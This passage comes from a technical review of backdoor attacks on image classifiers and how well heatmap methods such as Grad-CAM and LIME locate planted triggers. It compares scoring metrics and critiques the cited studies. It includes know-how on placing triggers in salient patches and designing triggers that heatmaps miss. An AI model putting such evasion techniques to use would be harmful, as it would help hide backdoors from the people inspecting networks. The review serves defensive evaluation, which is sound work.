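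The table also suggests why a ranking of single inputs might fail. On Walker2d, number 1 is among the three most salient, and it belongs both to the set with 88.0% success and to the one with 1.3%, so its effect must depend on which other numbers change with it. The trigger's values also matter, and a map of positions doesn't include them. With numbers 8, 9 and 10 on HalfCheetah, success ranged from 0% to 55.7% depending on how the researchers chose the values.

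### Saliency without a model

te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025), in *BadPatches*, chose positions with an image saliency map. They studied mixture-of-experts networks, which divide a picture into patches and send each one to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Some of these networks save computation by discarding patches that look uninformative, so a trigger in an empty corner may never reach an expert. The researchers therefore put triggers in the patches that stood out most, which usually contained the main object. They found these patches by analysing the picture's frequency spectrum, without consulting the network.

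One experiment compared a black square of 12 by 12 pixels in the upper left corner with 16 squares of 3 by 3 pixels in the most salient patches, so both triggers changed 144 pixels. With 0.05% of the training pictures poisoned, the corner square succeeded 1.6% of the time on the V-MoE network, and the salient squares succeeded 84.5% of the time. The standard deviations over five training runs were 0.4 and 1.8 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, the difference almost disappeared, and the success rates were 98.4% and 100%.

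But the comparison changes both the number of squares and their position, and there is no control with 16 squares in random patches. Squares in every patch did slightly better still, with 86.1%, although that version changes many more pixels. ViMoE, one of the other networks, discards no patches, yet its success rate rose from 15.6% to 87.1%. Its patches are 14 by 14 pixels, so a 12 by 12 square placed exactly in the corner would fit inside one of them, and splitting between patches wouldn't explain the 15.6% rate either. Having many copies of the trigger may therefore account for much of the improvement, at least in ViMoE.

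### What a defender can use

A clean model's sensitivity map is a weak guide to what the model would learn from poisoned data. The best evidence in its favour is a gain of up to 7.5 points in lane detection, but the runs weren't repeated and the control task showed no gain. A defender shouldn't use such a map to decide which regions are safe to ignore, because even randomly placed triggers succeeded 58% to 81% of the time on the road scenes, and the chest X-ray network learned the trigger wherever it appeared.

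Position sensitivity is more useful to a defender, since a trigger that works in only one place is easy to disrupt. Li and colleagues flipped every test picture, which lowered VGG-19's accuracy on clean pictures only from 91.9% to 91.0%. Shrinking the pictures by four pixels and padding them at random reduced attack success to 1.6%, but also lowered accuracy to 87.6%. Neither step requires knowledge of the trigger or access to the network's weights. However, a symmetrical trigger still succeeded 95.7% of the time after flipping, and neither step works if the attacker varied the trigger's position during training.

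The same sensitivity affects the paste test for suspected triggers. A defender should paste the region at its original coordinates, because a shift of three pixels could make a real trigger look harmless. If the region triggers the attack there, the defender can paste it at other positions to build a success map, which shows whether flipping or shrinking pictures is likely to stop the attack.

Placement may also affect how hard a backdoor is to remove. Te Lintelo and colleagues took two backdoored V-MoE networks, removed the neurons that were inactive on clean pictures, and briefly retrained both networks on clean data. Averaged over three runs, the attack's success rate fell from 63.6% to about 4% for the corner square, but only from 93.3% to between 31% and 35% for the squares in salient patches. They suggest that the salient-patch backdoor uses the same experts as the features of ordinary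 objects, which makes it harder to remove without harming the network. That backdoor also used more squares, which might again be part of the reason.

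## Measuring heatmaps against planted triggers

Several groups have planted triggers to measure how well heatmaps find them, but the groups disagree about which methods work best. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they turn a heatmap into a region and what they count as finding the trigger.

### Seven methods on 36 networks

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers, using the VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet architectures. Eighteen of the networks had one target label and a grey square as the trigger. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and appeared either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other 18 had eight target labels each, with a trigger of a different texture, colour or shape for each label. The researchers stamped triggers on 100 test pictures and computed heatmaps for those that the network then misclassified as intended.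 They compared the input gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM, occlusion, feature ablation and LIME.

To get a region from a heatmap, they smooth it, find the outlines of its bright areas with the Canny edge detector, a standard image-processing algorithm, and draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the outlines. They then compute three scores:

```
intersection over union (IOU)   area shared with the trigger's rectangle
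                                / area of the two rectangles together
recovering rate                 share of pictures that get the correct label
                                after the original pixels return to the rectangle
recovering difference           pixels that still differ from the original picture
                                / non-zero pixels in the original picture
```

Restoring the original pixels avoids the side effects of covering a region with grey. But an inspector doesn't have those pixels, so the recovering rate measures repair under ideal conditions.

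### Why overlap and recovery disagree

Suppose a 20-by-20-pixel trigger lies entirely inside a detected rectangle of 40 by 40 pixels. The IOU is 400/1,600 = 0.25, which looks poor, but restoring the rectangle removes the whole trigger. If the rectangle instead covers three quarters of the trigger and nothing else, the IOU is 0.75, but the remaining quarter may still activate the backdoor. Lin and colleagues show an example from AlexNet in which the rectangle matches a small trigger almost perfectly, yet the few remaining trigger pixels still prevent the correct label from returning.

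The two scores can even rank the methods in opposite ways. These are the results for a ResNet-50 network with a 20-by-20-pixel trigger in the corner:

| Method | IOU | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Input gradient | 0.26 | 0.56 |

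Grad-CAM has the lowest IOU and the highest recovering rate. Lin and colleagues explain that its region completely covered the trigger on ResNet-50. If so, an IOU of 0.16 corresponds to a region of 400/0.16 = 2,500 pixels, or about 50 by 50. One hot cell would produce a region close to that size. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 picture, and after interpolation a hot corner cell fades to zero about 48 pixels from the edge. The IOU therefore depends heavily on the trigger's size relative to a cell's. It rose to 0.59 for the 40-pixel trigger and 0.74 for the 60-pixel one.

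On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had an IOU of 0.17 for a 40-pixel trigger in the corner, almost the same as in the table, but the recovering rate was only 0.13. Grad-CAM highlighted only a small area inside the square trigger, and the rest of it still activated the backdoor. A low IOU can therefore mean that the highlighted region is too large or too small, and only a region that is too large is harmless when the aim is to disable the trigger.

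The recovering rate has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalise large regions. A method that highlighted the entire picture would restore every original pixel and get a perfect score on both the recovering rate and the recovering difference. The IOU is therefore more useful for showing a colleague what the trigger looks like, while the recovering rate, considered together with the size of the region, is more useful for disabling it.

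### Whether LIME finds the entire trigger

Lin and colleagues claim in their abstract that six of the seven methods fail to highlight the trigger completely and that only one, which works without access to the network's internals (LIME), can uncover all of it. But LIME's average IOU on a network ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, with a mean of 0.39 over the 36 networks, and it was the highest of the seven methods on only two networks.

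The recovering rates are much better. Among the 18 networks with one target label, LIME had the best rate on eight and averaged 0.82. Among the 18 with eight target labels, it had the best rate on 14 and averaged 0.97. These results support the narrower claim that LIME's region usually includes enough of the trigger to disable it.

Lin and colleagues also report that LIME often matched the trigger exactly. An average IOU of 0.39 could fit that if LIME matched the trigger perfectly on some pictures and missed it completely on the rest. But on the networks with eight target labels, a recovering rate of 0.97 means there were few complete misses, so most of the imperfect regions there must have been too large or have covered only part of the trigger.

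LIME's lowest IOUs, between 0.13 and 0.18, are for triggers that differed in shape. Some of these results may come from very few pictures. For such triggers at random positions, all seven recovering rates are multiples of one quarter on VGG-16 and multiples of one seventh on the corresponding ResNet-50. This suggests that only about four pictures were averaged for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-50, or small multiples of those numbers. The backdoors with different shapes were also among the weakest, which would leave fewer misclassified pictures to explain.

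Larger triggers were harder to remove. LIME's recovering rate for corner triggers on VGG-16 fell from 0.98 at 20 pixels to 0.75 at 40 and 0.60 at 60. Position also mattered, particularly for occlusion and feature ablation, which generally did better with corner triggers. Both divide the picture into fixed windows or groups, and a square in the corner is more likely to line up with these than one at a random position. Lin and colleagues used each method's default settings and note that other settings could have given better results. Methods that cover parts of the picture were much slower, and feature ablation took more than 75 seconds for one VGG-16 map.

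### Three changes to the scoring

*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the scoring procedure distorted these comparisons in three ways. First, it used the absolute values of gradients for some methods and signed values for others. Second, it selected pixels whose heat exceeded a fixed threshold, which could select a tiny spot in one picture and most of another. Third, it compared rectangles, although a rectangle around two separate bright spots also includes everything between them.

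Their corrected version uses absolute values for every method. It then selects the M hottest pixels, where M is the number of pixels in the trigger, and compares these pixels directly with the trigger's. For a nine-pixel trigger, a heatmap that gets k pixels right therefore has

IOU = k / (18 − k)

With eight correct pixels, the IOU is 8/10 = 0.80, and with five it is 5/13, or about 0.38.

They tested both versions on eight ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The trigger was a white 3×3-pixel square or a pattern resembling a compass, placed in the corner or at a random position. On CIFAR-10, LIME's average rank among the seven methods went from 6.25 to 1.00, and its IOU rose from between 0.002 and 0.184 to at least 0.964. On GTSRB, its average rank went from 6.50 to 1.25. Replacing the threshold had the largest effect of the three changes.

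The old scores were too low to be much use for judging LIME. A rectangle around the whole 32-by-32-pixel picture would have an IOU of 9/1,024, or 0.009, with the white square. On CIFAR-10, the old procedure gave LIME 0.002 and 0.006 on the two networks with that trigger, lower than the score for highlighting the whole picture.

The corrected procedure uses the number of pixels in the trigger, which no inspector would know. Ya and colleagues therefore also tried Otsu's method, which chooses a threshold for each map from the distribution of its values. LIME still had an average rank of 1.00 on both datasets.

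White triggers may suit LIME particularly well. If LIME works with superpixels, a small white shape on a darker background may get its own superpixel, and selecting that superpixel would then get almost every pixel right. White pencil and triangle shapes would have the same advantage, and LIME scored above 0.97 on those too. A trigger in several colours would be a harder test.

Grad-CAM came last under the corrected scoring, with an IOU of at most 0.012. Nine pixels chosen at random from a CIFAR-10 picture would have an average IOU of about 0.004 with a nine-pixel trigger, so Grad-CAM performed at about chance level on many of these networks. Its recovering rate of 1.00 on ResNet-50 is consistent with this, because a coarse spot that covers a trigger can help repair a large picture even if its nine hottest pixels miss the trigger.

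After the correction, the input gradient and guided backpropagation have identical IOUs on every network, to four decimal places where the paper gives that many. The two methods normally produce different maps, so the program may have computed the same map for both. This doesn't affect LIME's lead, but it makes the comparison between the two gradient methods uninformative.

### Trigger generalisation

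Ya and colleagues raise the deeper objection that tests with planted triggers treat the trigger used in training as the correct answer, when the network may have learned a different rule. Suppose the trigger is a three-by-three square, but the network responds only to its top row. A heatmap that highlights only those three pixels is right about the network, yet its IOU with the square is 3/9, or 0.33. A heatmap that highlights all nine pixels gets a perfect score, even though it includes six that the network does not respond to.

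The network may also respond to patterns in other places, which Ya and colleagues call trigger generalisation. To measure it, they used Neural Cleanse to search 1,000 times, from random starting points, for patterns that make the network assign the target label. Many of the patterns they found were far from the original trigger but activated the target label more strongly than the trigger did.

They then stamped pictures with three of these synthesised patterns per dataset and repeated the corrected test. LIME's IOU on CIFAR-10 fell from above 0.96 to between 0.07 and 0.31. The order of the methods also changed. On GTSRB, LIME's average rank worsened from 1.25 to 3.00, while feature ablation's improved from 2.75 to 1.33.

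The researchers take this as evidence that planted triggers give unreliable results, but it may instead show that LIME has difficulty with this kind of pattern. The patterns Neural Cleanse found on CIFAR-10 had an average total mask strength of about 21, compared with 9 for the white square, and they can consist of scattered pixels, which don't fit neatly into superpixels. The network might also need only part of a synthesised pattern. The answer key would then be wrong for that pattern but not for the original trigger.

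If the network uses only part of the planted trigger, the benchmark's answer for the stamped picture is wrong. But if the network responds to the whole trigger and also to an unrelated pattern elsewhere, the benchmark's answer is still correct, because the unrelated pattern isn't in that picture. Finding such patterns is evidence only for the second case. To test for the first, one could remove the trigger's pixels in different combinations and see which of them the label depends on.

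### Training a network to accept only one trigger

Ya and colleagues try to solve the problem by training networks that respond only to the planted trigger. Each round of training has two steps. With M and Δ for the mask and pattern of the planted trigger, and M' and Δ' for those of a rival pattern, the steps are:

The rival is built by choosing M' and Δ' to minimise `loss(target label, picture with rival) + μ·|M'|`, while M' covers at most 5% of the planted trigger.

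2. Adjust the network to minimise
   loss(correct label, clean picture)
   + loss(target label, picture with planted trigger)
   + loss(correct label, picture with rival)
```

The first step searches for the most effective small pattern that differs from the trigger, and the second trains the network not to respond to it. This is a min-max problem because the search maximizes the pattern's effectiveness while the training minimizes it. For a nine-pixel trigger, a 5% overlap is less than half a pixel, so the pattern must lie almost entirely outside the trigger.

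The network learns nothing useful from weak rivals, so the program increases μ if a rival is more than twice the size of the trigger, and reduces μ if the rival is much smaller than the trigger and less effective. It restarts the search if the rival is too weak or overlaps the trigger too much. A simpler version, which penalised patterns according to their distance from the trigger, failed on CIFAR-10 because most of the rivals it found couldn't activate the backdoor.

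To check the result, the researchers ran three search programs 1,000 times each on ordinary backdoored networks and on the specially trained ones. They counted how many of the patterns worked almost as well as the planted trigger, and what share of those overlapped with it sufficiently. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Search program | Working patterns, ordinary network | Share near the trigger | Working patterns, special training | Share near the trigger |
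|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | 42.2% | 63 | 100% |
| TABOR | 1,000 | 18.8% | 12 | 83.3% |
| Pixel Backdoor | 1,000 | 10.3% | 6 | 100% |

Some of the apparently large improvement probably comes from the search itself, because the researchers used different search settings for the two kinds of network. With Neural Cleanse, the penalty on the pattern's size was more than 1,000 times stronger for the specially trained network, and the search ran for three rounds through the data instead of ten. They explain that they chose the settings that worked best for each network, but a stronger penalty favours small patterns, and a shorter search may find fewer patterns that work. The standard for "near" was also lenient. On GTSRB, the IOU only had to exceed 0.18, which two nine-pixel patterns can do by sharing three pixels.

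The special training reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 91.7% to 78.3%, and on traffic signs from 97.6% to 93.9%. Ya and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for a network used only to test heatmaps, since the planted trigger still worked on more than 90% of pictures. But the test is meant to show how heatmaps behave on networks that people use, and a network trained to ignore a new rival pattern in every round may not be typical of those.

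The average ranks on CIFAR-10 also raise doubts about whether the special training was necessary:

| Method | Old scoring | Corrected scoring | Corrected, synthesised triggers | Corrected, special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 | 4.50 | 5.67 | 5.00 |
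| Input gradient | 5.25 | 4.75 | 4.67 | 4.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 | 4.75 | 4.67 | 4.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |

Reducing trigger generalisation barely changed the corrected scores. The second and last columns are nearly the same, and LIME's IOU was above 0.96 in both. This suggests that generalisation had not seriously distorted the corrected scores. Changing the scoring affected the results far more than changing the network did. Occlusion's average rank is 2.00 or better in all four columns.

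Ya and colleagues also asked ten people to grade heatmaps for ten traffic-sign pictures, and the average ranks were identical to those from the specially trained networks. This agreement is weak support, since people who can see a white square in the picture will tend to prefer heatmaps that highlight it, regardless of what the network uses.

### Alternative triggers in 2026

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) study the same phenomenon, but to learn whether neutralising the planted trigger also removes the backdoor. They argue that other patterns can still activate the backdoor.

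Their method looks at a picture's features, the list of 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. They average the features of clean pictures, average those of the same pictures with the trigger, and take the difference as the backdoor's direction, d, scaled to length 1. Then they change a clean picture in small steps to increase

−loss(target label, x) + β · (features of x) · d

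The first term pushes the network towards the target label, and the second pushes the features in the direction the trigger moves them. No pixel may change by more than 32/255, about an eighth of the full range from black to white.

On a CIFAR-10 network with a white square as the planted trigger, this succeeded on 99.8% of pictures. Across 24 combinations of network, dataset and trigger, the success rate ranged from 63.4% to 100%. The researchers also tried two published methods for repairing backdoored networks. The first reduced the white square's success rate to 8.9%, but a new search found changes that worked on 63.4% of pictures. After the second, the rates were 11.7% for the white square and 80.9% for the changes found by a new search.

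These results don't prove that the changes use the backdoor. A standard adversarial attack, which omits the second term, succeeded on 99.9% of pictures with the same limit on pixel changes. Such attacks also work on networks without backdoors, and Abad and colleagues don't report running their search on a clean network. Adding d directly to the features of clean pictures did raise the average probability of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%. But any direction towards the features of the target class might do the same, so a direction computed from clean pictures of that class would be a useful control.

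Their changes also differ for each picture and can affect all of its pixels, so they are not substitutes for a nine-pixel square in the way Ya and colleagues' patterns are meant to be. Restoring the square's pixels returns a stamped picture to its clean version, which is more relevant to heatmap tests. Although other changes would produce the same label, the square is just as responsible for the label of that picture. But a heatmap that finds the square hasn't found everything the network would respond to.

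### BackX

Yang and colleagues used the BackX benchmark to test nine methods. Grad-CAM and FullGrad enlarge maps from inside the network. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided Grad-CAM are based on input gradients. The other four are integrated gradients and three variants that use different baselines or paths. The triggers were a partly transparent watermark and the sample-specific noise of Li and colleagues.

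BackX replaces the hottest k% of a stamped picture's pixels with those of the clean picture, for increasing values of k, and measures the remaining attack success rate. With a good heatmap, this rate falls quickly. Because k is the same for every method, no method can gain an advantage by highlighting a larger region, as it could with the recovering rate.

A second score, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the hottest k% of the picture's pixels. If the trigger covers k% of the picture, recall equals precision, the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the trigger. Recall isn't useful for a trigger that covers the whole picture, because any 10% of the pixels contains 10% of the trigger.

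The third score measures how far the repair moves the logits back to their clean values:

```
target label    a = (repaired − clean) / (stamped − clean)
correct label   b = (repaired − stamped) / (clean − stamped)
score           b² + (1 − a)²
```

Suppose the target's logit is 2 for the clean picture, 12 for the stamped one and 4 after repair, so a = 2/10 = 0.2. If the correct label's logits for the same three pictures are 9, 3 and 6, then b = 3/6 = 0.5. The score is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89, compared with 2 for a perfect repair. The network now gives the correct label, since 6 is greater than 4, so a score based only on labels would count this as a complete success. Using both logits also reveals when replacing the pixels a heatmap selects weakens the target label without restoring the evidence for the correct one. All nine methods were better at weakening the target label than at restoring that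 evidence.

The gradient-based methods and the variants of integrated gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM and FullGrad. The gradient-based methods did best on CIFAR-10, and the variants of integrated gradients did best on traffic signs. SmoothGrad and AGI, a variant of integrated gradients that uses adversarial examples, were best at locating the trigger.

### How settings affect the ranking

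The choice between signed and absolute scores can affect a result as much as the choice of method. Yang and colleagues found that absolute values improved the gradient-based methods on all three of their datasets but made little difference to Grad-CAM. The benefit for integrated gradients shrank as the pictures got darker, perhaps because a dark picture is closer to a black baseline. Ya and colleagues' rule of using absolute values everywhere is therefore uniform but not necessarily fair to methods whose signs carry information.

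Explaining the logit instead of the probability helped the gradient-based and integrated methods locate triggers, while Grad-CAM and FullGrad tended to do better with probabilities. These differences shrank as the number of classes grew. For the integrated methods in the final comparison, the main text lists logits but the appendix lists probabilities. Since the paper's own results show that this choice matters, the discrepancy makes the ranking harder to trust.

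They also chose each group's settings by its performance on the same three datasets they used to compare the methods. This gives every group a chance to do well, but the final scores may be slightly too optimistic. An inspector with a new network can't tune the settings this way because she doesn't know where the trigger is.

Yang and colleagues trained separate networks with watermarks of different strengths, up to fully opaque, and found that trigger recall did not improve with visibility. Changing the share of poisoned training pictures between 0.1% and 10% also had only a limited effect. They suggest that a network can learn a clear trigger without adjusting its weights very precisely, so its response to the trigger's pixels is less focused. Saturation could also contribute, although it would explain low scores for plain gradients better than for integrated gradients.

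BackX includes neither LIME nor occlusion, so it can't show whether gradient-based methods are better than those two. Yang and colleagues left them out, citing earlier work on their unreliability and the heavy computation they require. Yet LIME, occlusion and feature ablation are the top three methods in Ya and colleagues' corrected ranking, which omits SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The only methods both studies tested are the input gradient, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM, and both found that guided Grad-CAM locates triggers better than Grad-CAM. Choosing between LIME and SmoothGrad would require testing them on the same networks, with the same rule for selecting pixels.

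### Comparing heatmaps with simple baselines

A heatmap can score well on a planted trigger without revealing anything about the network. In half of Lin and colleagues' networks, the trigger is always in the bottom right corner. A program that highlighted a square of the right size there in every picture, without running the network, would have an IOU of 1.00. Placing the trigger at random positions prevents this, but an ordinary edge detector might still find a square whose sharp edges stand out from the background.

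In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 attribution methods and an edge detector on planted triggers. They report that the methods often failed to identify the triggers, even when given pictures that contained them. The edge detector is a particularly relevant comparison for guided backpropagation, whose maps can resemble the input picture, because it might highlight the same outlines much faster.

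The recovering rate and the attack success rate after repair need a baseline too, because some triggers stop working when only a few of their pixels change, and every heatmap would then appear to work. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of their test with sample-specific noise because restoring randomly selected pixels was enough to disable the trigger.

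## Triggers that heatmaps miss

Heatmaps most easily find triggers that are compact patches separate from the main object. SentiNet assumes this kind of trigger. A heatmap can miss a trigger that is very small, covers the whole picture, lies on an object the heatmap already highlights, or is an arrangement of two objects. But some reported failures come less from the trigger than from which label or part of the network the researchers chose to map.

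### Triggers smaller than a cell of the map

Grad-CAM's cells are often larger than the trigger. The version of ResNet-18 commonly used for CIFAR-10 ends in a 4-by-4 grid of cells, each 8 pixels wide, so a 3-by-3-pixel trigger covers about 14% of a cell. The trigger can still show up on the map, because a cell's value depends on how strongly the network responds to a pattern, and a backdoored network can respond strongly to a tiny one. But the map can't show where the trigger is within the cell, or any gap between the trigger and an object in the next cell.

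In the chest X-ray experiments by Nwadike and colleagues, the triggers ranged from a single black pixel to 4 by 4 pixels. In their example, Grad-CAM still responded to the trigger, and it located the trigger more precisely when applied to a middle layer than to the last layer. A likely reason is that each cell in the last layer responds to a wider area of the picture. The cells themselves were the same size, because both layers' feature maps had the same dimensions.

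Clear reports of heatmaps missing a trigger only because it was smaller than a cell seem to be rare. Instead, the problem appears as poor overlap scores, such as Grad-CAM's near-chance results in Ya and colleagues' corrected ranking.

### Triggers spread over the whole picture

Suppose a trigger raises the target label's logit by 10, and an attribution method divides this equally among the trigger's pixels. If the trigger is a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, each pixel gets 10/400 = 0.025. If it covers a whole picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each gets 10/50,176, or about 0.0002. Now suppose the picture also shows a cat that takes up 5,000 pixels and adds 2 to the same logit, or 0.0004 per pixel. Because the trigger covers the cat too, the cat's pixels each score about 0.0006, and the background pixels about 0.0002. The cat is the brightest part of the map, although the trigger contributes five times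 as much in total.

A trigger can be faint without being spread out. Li and colleagues report that Grad-CAM found the trigger regions of a patch attack and a blended attack, but not those of their own attack, which uses sample-specific noise. They describe the blended trigger as having a region, so it was presumably a faint local pattern. If so, faintness alone did not hide it from Grad-CAM.

A heatmap that can't locate a spread-out trigger may still look abnormal. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) tested triggers that covered the whole picture. One made objects disappear from the network's output, and the Grad-CAM map for "background" was unusually hot across the whole picture. Another changed the objects' labels, and the map for the false label was hotter on all the objects than it was in clean pictures. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM might be able to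 detect its attacks, which is more credible because attack papers usually try to show that their attacks evade detection. An inspector could tell from such a map that something was wrong, but would have no small region to cut out and test.

### Measuring how much of the picture the network needs

The best evidence that defenders can detect spread-out triggers comes from Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, looks for the smallest part of a picture that still produces the same output. It learns a mask m, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, by minimising

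‖f(x) − f(x')‖₁ + α·‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m), where x' = m·x + (1 − m)·δ

Here f is the network's logits or its features at the last convolutional layer. The first term keeps the output the same, the second keeps the sum of the mask values small, and the third penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The removed parts take on a random colour δ, which changes at every step of the search. This avoids the baseline problem because no pixel can match a colour that keeps changing.

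Huang and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 11 attacks with 5% of the training pictures poisoned. For a clean picture, the mask was large and followed the main object. For the three attacks that used small patches or scattered pixels, the mask was small and highlighted the key part of the trigger. The other eight attacks used triggers that covered the whole picture, such as a blended pattern or WaNet's warp. Their masks were also small, but were mostly scattered pixels away from the main object.

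"Small" here refers to the sum of the mask values. When the researchers kept every pixel with a value above 0.05, the eight reduced triggers still covered about 40% of the picture (roughly 410 of 1,024 pixels). They used these reduced triggers to poison new training data and tested the resulting networks with the full triggers. The attacks worked nearly as well as before, and three worked slightly better. However, the researchers compared the reduced triggers only with the full ones, so the results don't show whether a random 40% of the pixels would have worked too.

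The method flags a picture as triggered if its mask sum is unusually low. For example, if the sums for known clean pictures average 300 with a standard deviation of 60, a defender could flag any picture with a sum below 180, which is two standard deviations below the average. Huang and colleagues report high AUROCs for a wide range of attacks. They also tested attackers who adapt to the method, and found that these attackers had to give up some of the attack's success or stealth to evade detection even partly.

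This uses the map's total as evidence, rather than the location of a bright spot. It also shows that other heatmaps can work when Grad-CAM fails. BackX, whose triggers included sample-specific noise, likewise found that Grad-CAM generally did worse than methods based on input gradients.

### Triggers on an object that is bright anyway

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning*, planted backdoors in networks that write captions for pictures. In one of their attacks, a faint pattern on a dog makes the network write "cat" in the caption, while the rest of the sentence still fits the picture. The pattern covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 256 by 256 picture, or 0.4% of its area. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in their main experiments.

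Grad-CAM's map became brighter around this trigger, but the brighter area merged with the bright region that already covered the dog and its surroundings. Fan and colleagues conclude that an observer would struggle to notice anything unusual. Their figure shows the change by placing the maps of the clean and triggered pictures side by side, but an inspector would have only the triggered picture. Subtracting the map for another label, as SentiNet does, probably wouldn't help, because a map for "dog" would cover the trigger too.

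*Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) describes a similar problem in networks that distinguish real faces from fake ones. When the trigger was an ordinary patch in the corner, the heat was mainly there, outside the face. With the paper's own triggers, it was on the mouth or over the whole face. The paper takes this to mean that facial features activate the backdoor. If so, the maps are correct, but the backdoor is hard to spot because an inspector expects a forgery detector to respond to mouths and faces.

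*An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) reports that the heat stayed on the main content of the picture whether or not the trigger was present. This is a particular problem for Februus, which would cover and repaint the object being classified. The X-ray experiments don't show how often this happens, since Nwadike and colleagues did not study triggers in places where a doctor would expect to see heat.

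An inspector can still search inside the bright region by covering small pieces of it, as Zhou and colleagues' evolutionary search does. If covering a patch of fur changes the prediction from "cat" back to "dog", that patch may contain the trigger.

### Triggers in the relation between two objects

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses a spatial relation as the trigger, in this case a person holding an umbrella overhead. The researchers trained object detectors to label such a person as a stop sign, or to leave the person out of the output. In videos where the arrangement varied, the attacks succeeded on average in 95.4% to 98.0% of the frames where the person held the umbrella overhead. They activated in 0.5% to 3.9% of the frames where the person and umbrella were arranged differently, so neither object is the trigger by itself.

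Zhao and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for one of the detectors, Yolo-V8. When it labelled the person as a stop sign, the heat was spread over the person and the umbrella, with no unusually hot spot. This map may well be correct, because both objects contribute to the false label. But a heatmap has only one number per pixel, so it can't show that the label depends on where the umbrella is relative to the person. Moving the umbrella to the person's side would test this better than covering it, because only the arrangement of the two objects would change.

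When the person disappeared from the output, the heatmap was not particularly hot in any relevant region. An attribution method needs an output to explain, and here the error is a missing detection. One way to deal with this is to map the score for "background", as *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* does.

A finer grid could make a relation harder to see. The other detector, Yolo-V3, makes predictions on grids of different sizes. Its 40-by-40 grid gave a high probability of a stop sign at the triggered person's position, but its 80-by-80 grid did not, probably because the finer grid's cells respond to areas too small to include both the person and the umbrella.

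Detector Cleanse, another defence, also had trouble with these triggers. It adds features from clean pictures to each detected object and checks how the predictions change. It flagged only 16.7% of the triggered samples in the false-label attack and 3.3% in the disappearance attack.

### The same patch in four networks

*SoK* compared Grad-CAM maps of four networks trained on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels. The trigger was a black square in the top left corner, about 10 pixels wide, or 8% of the picture's width. The researchers made maps for both the correct label and the target label, on clean and triggered pictures, and repeated this on networks without a backdoor.

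When the square was present, the heat moved to it in the backdoored ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet networks, most clearly in ResNet and VGG. The square made no noticeable difference in the clean versions of these networks. AlexNet's map covered the whole picture even when the square was there.

It is unclear whether the heatmap failed here. The main text links AlexNet's maps to its poor performance on the backdoor task, but the appendix describes the chosen settings as ensuring a successful backdoor. The paper also reports that attacks on AlexNet with CIFAR-10 reached high success rates only when the trigger was in the middle. If the corner trigger rarely changed AlexNet's label, a map that doesn't highlight it is correct. Lin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by mapping only pictures that the trigger had caused the network to misclassify.

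The architecture could also matter. ResNet and GoogLeNet average each feature map just before the final layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. AlexNet has several layers after its feature maps that can treat each position differently, so positive and negative gradients may cancel in the average. But VGG has similar layers, and its heatmap did move to the square, so this can't be the whole explanation.

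### How much the attack papers prove

Most reports of missed triggers come from papers that propose an attack and try to show that it is hard to detect. They typically show heatmaps for only a few pictures, all made with Grad-CAM. For example, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) shows similar-looking maps from a clean and a backdoored network, and infers that a defence based on Grad-CAM would fail. But maps that look similar after rescaling can differ in their original values. A stronger test would run the defence on many triggered pictures and count how many it flagged or repaired.

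A heatmap can also miss a trigger because of the label it is computed for. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) finds that the maps of clean and triggered pictures look alike, but it computes them for the true labels. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a backdoored network's map for the target label highlighted the trigger, while its map for the true label was different. Similar maps for the true label are therefore weak evidence about whether a map for the target label would have found the trigger.

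A heatmap can also miss a trigger because it maps a part of the network that the backdoor doesn't use. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) used a trigger that changed each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. On three datasets, the Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-18 looked similar with and without the trigger, which they attribute to the trigger's subtlety. But their backdoor is in an added connection that bypasses the convolutional layers. Grad-CAM maps only those layers, so it could miss even a conspicuous trigger that acted through that connection.

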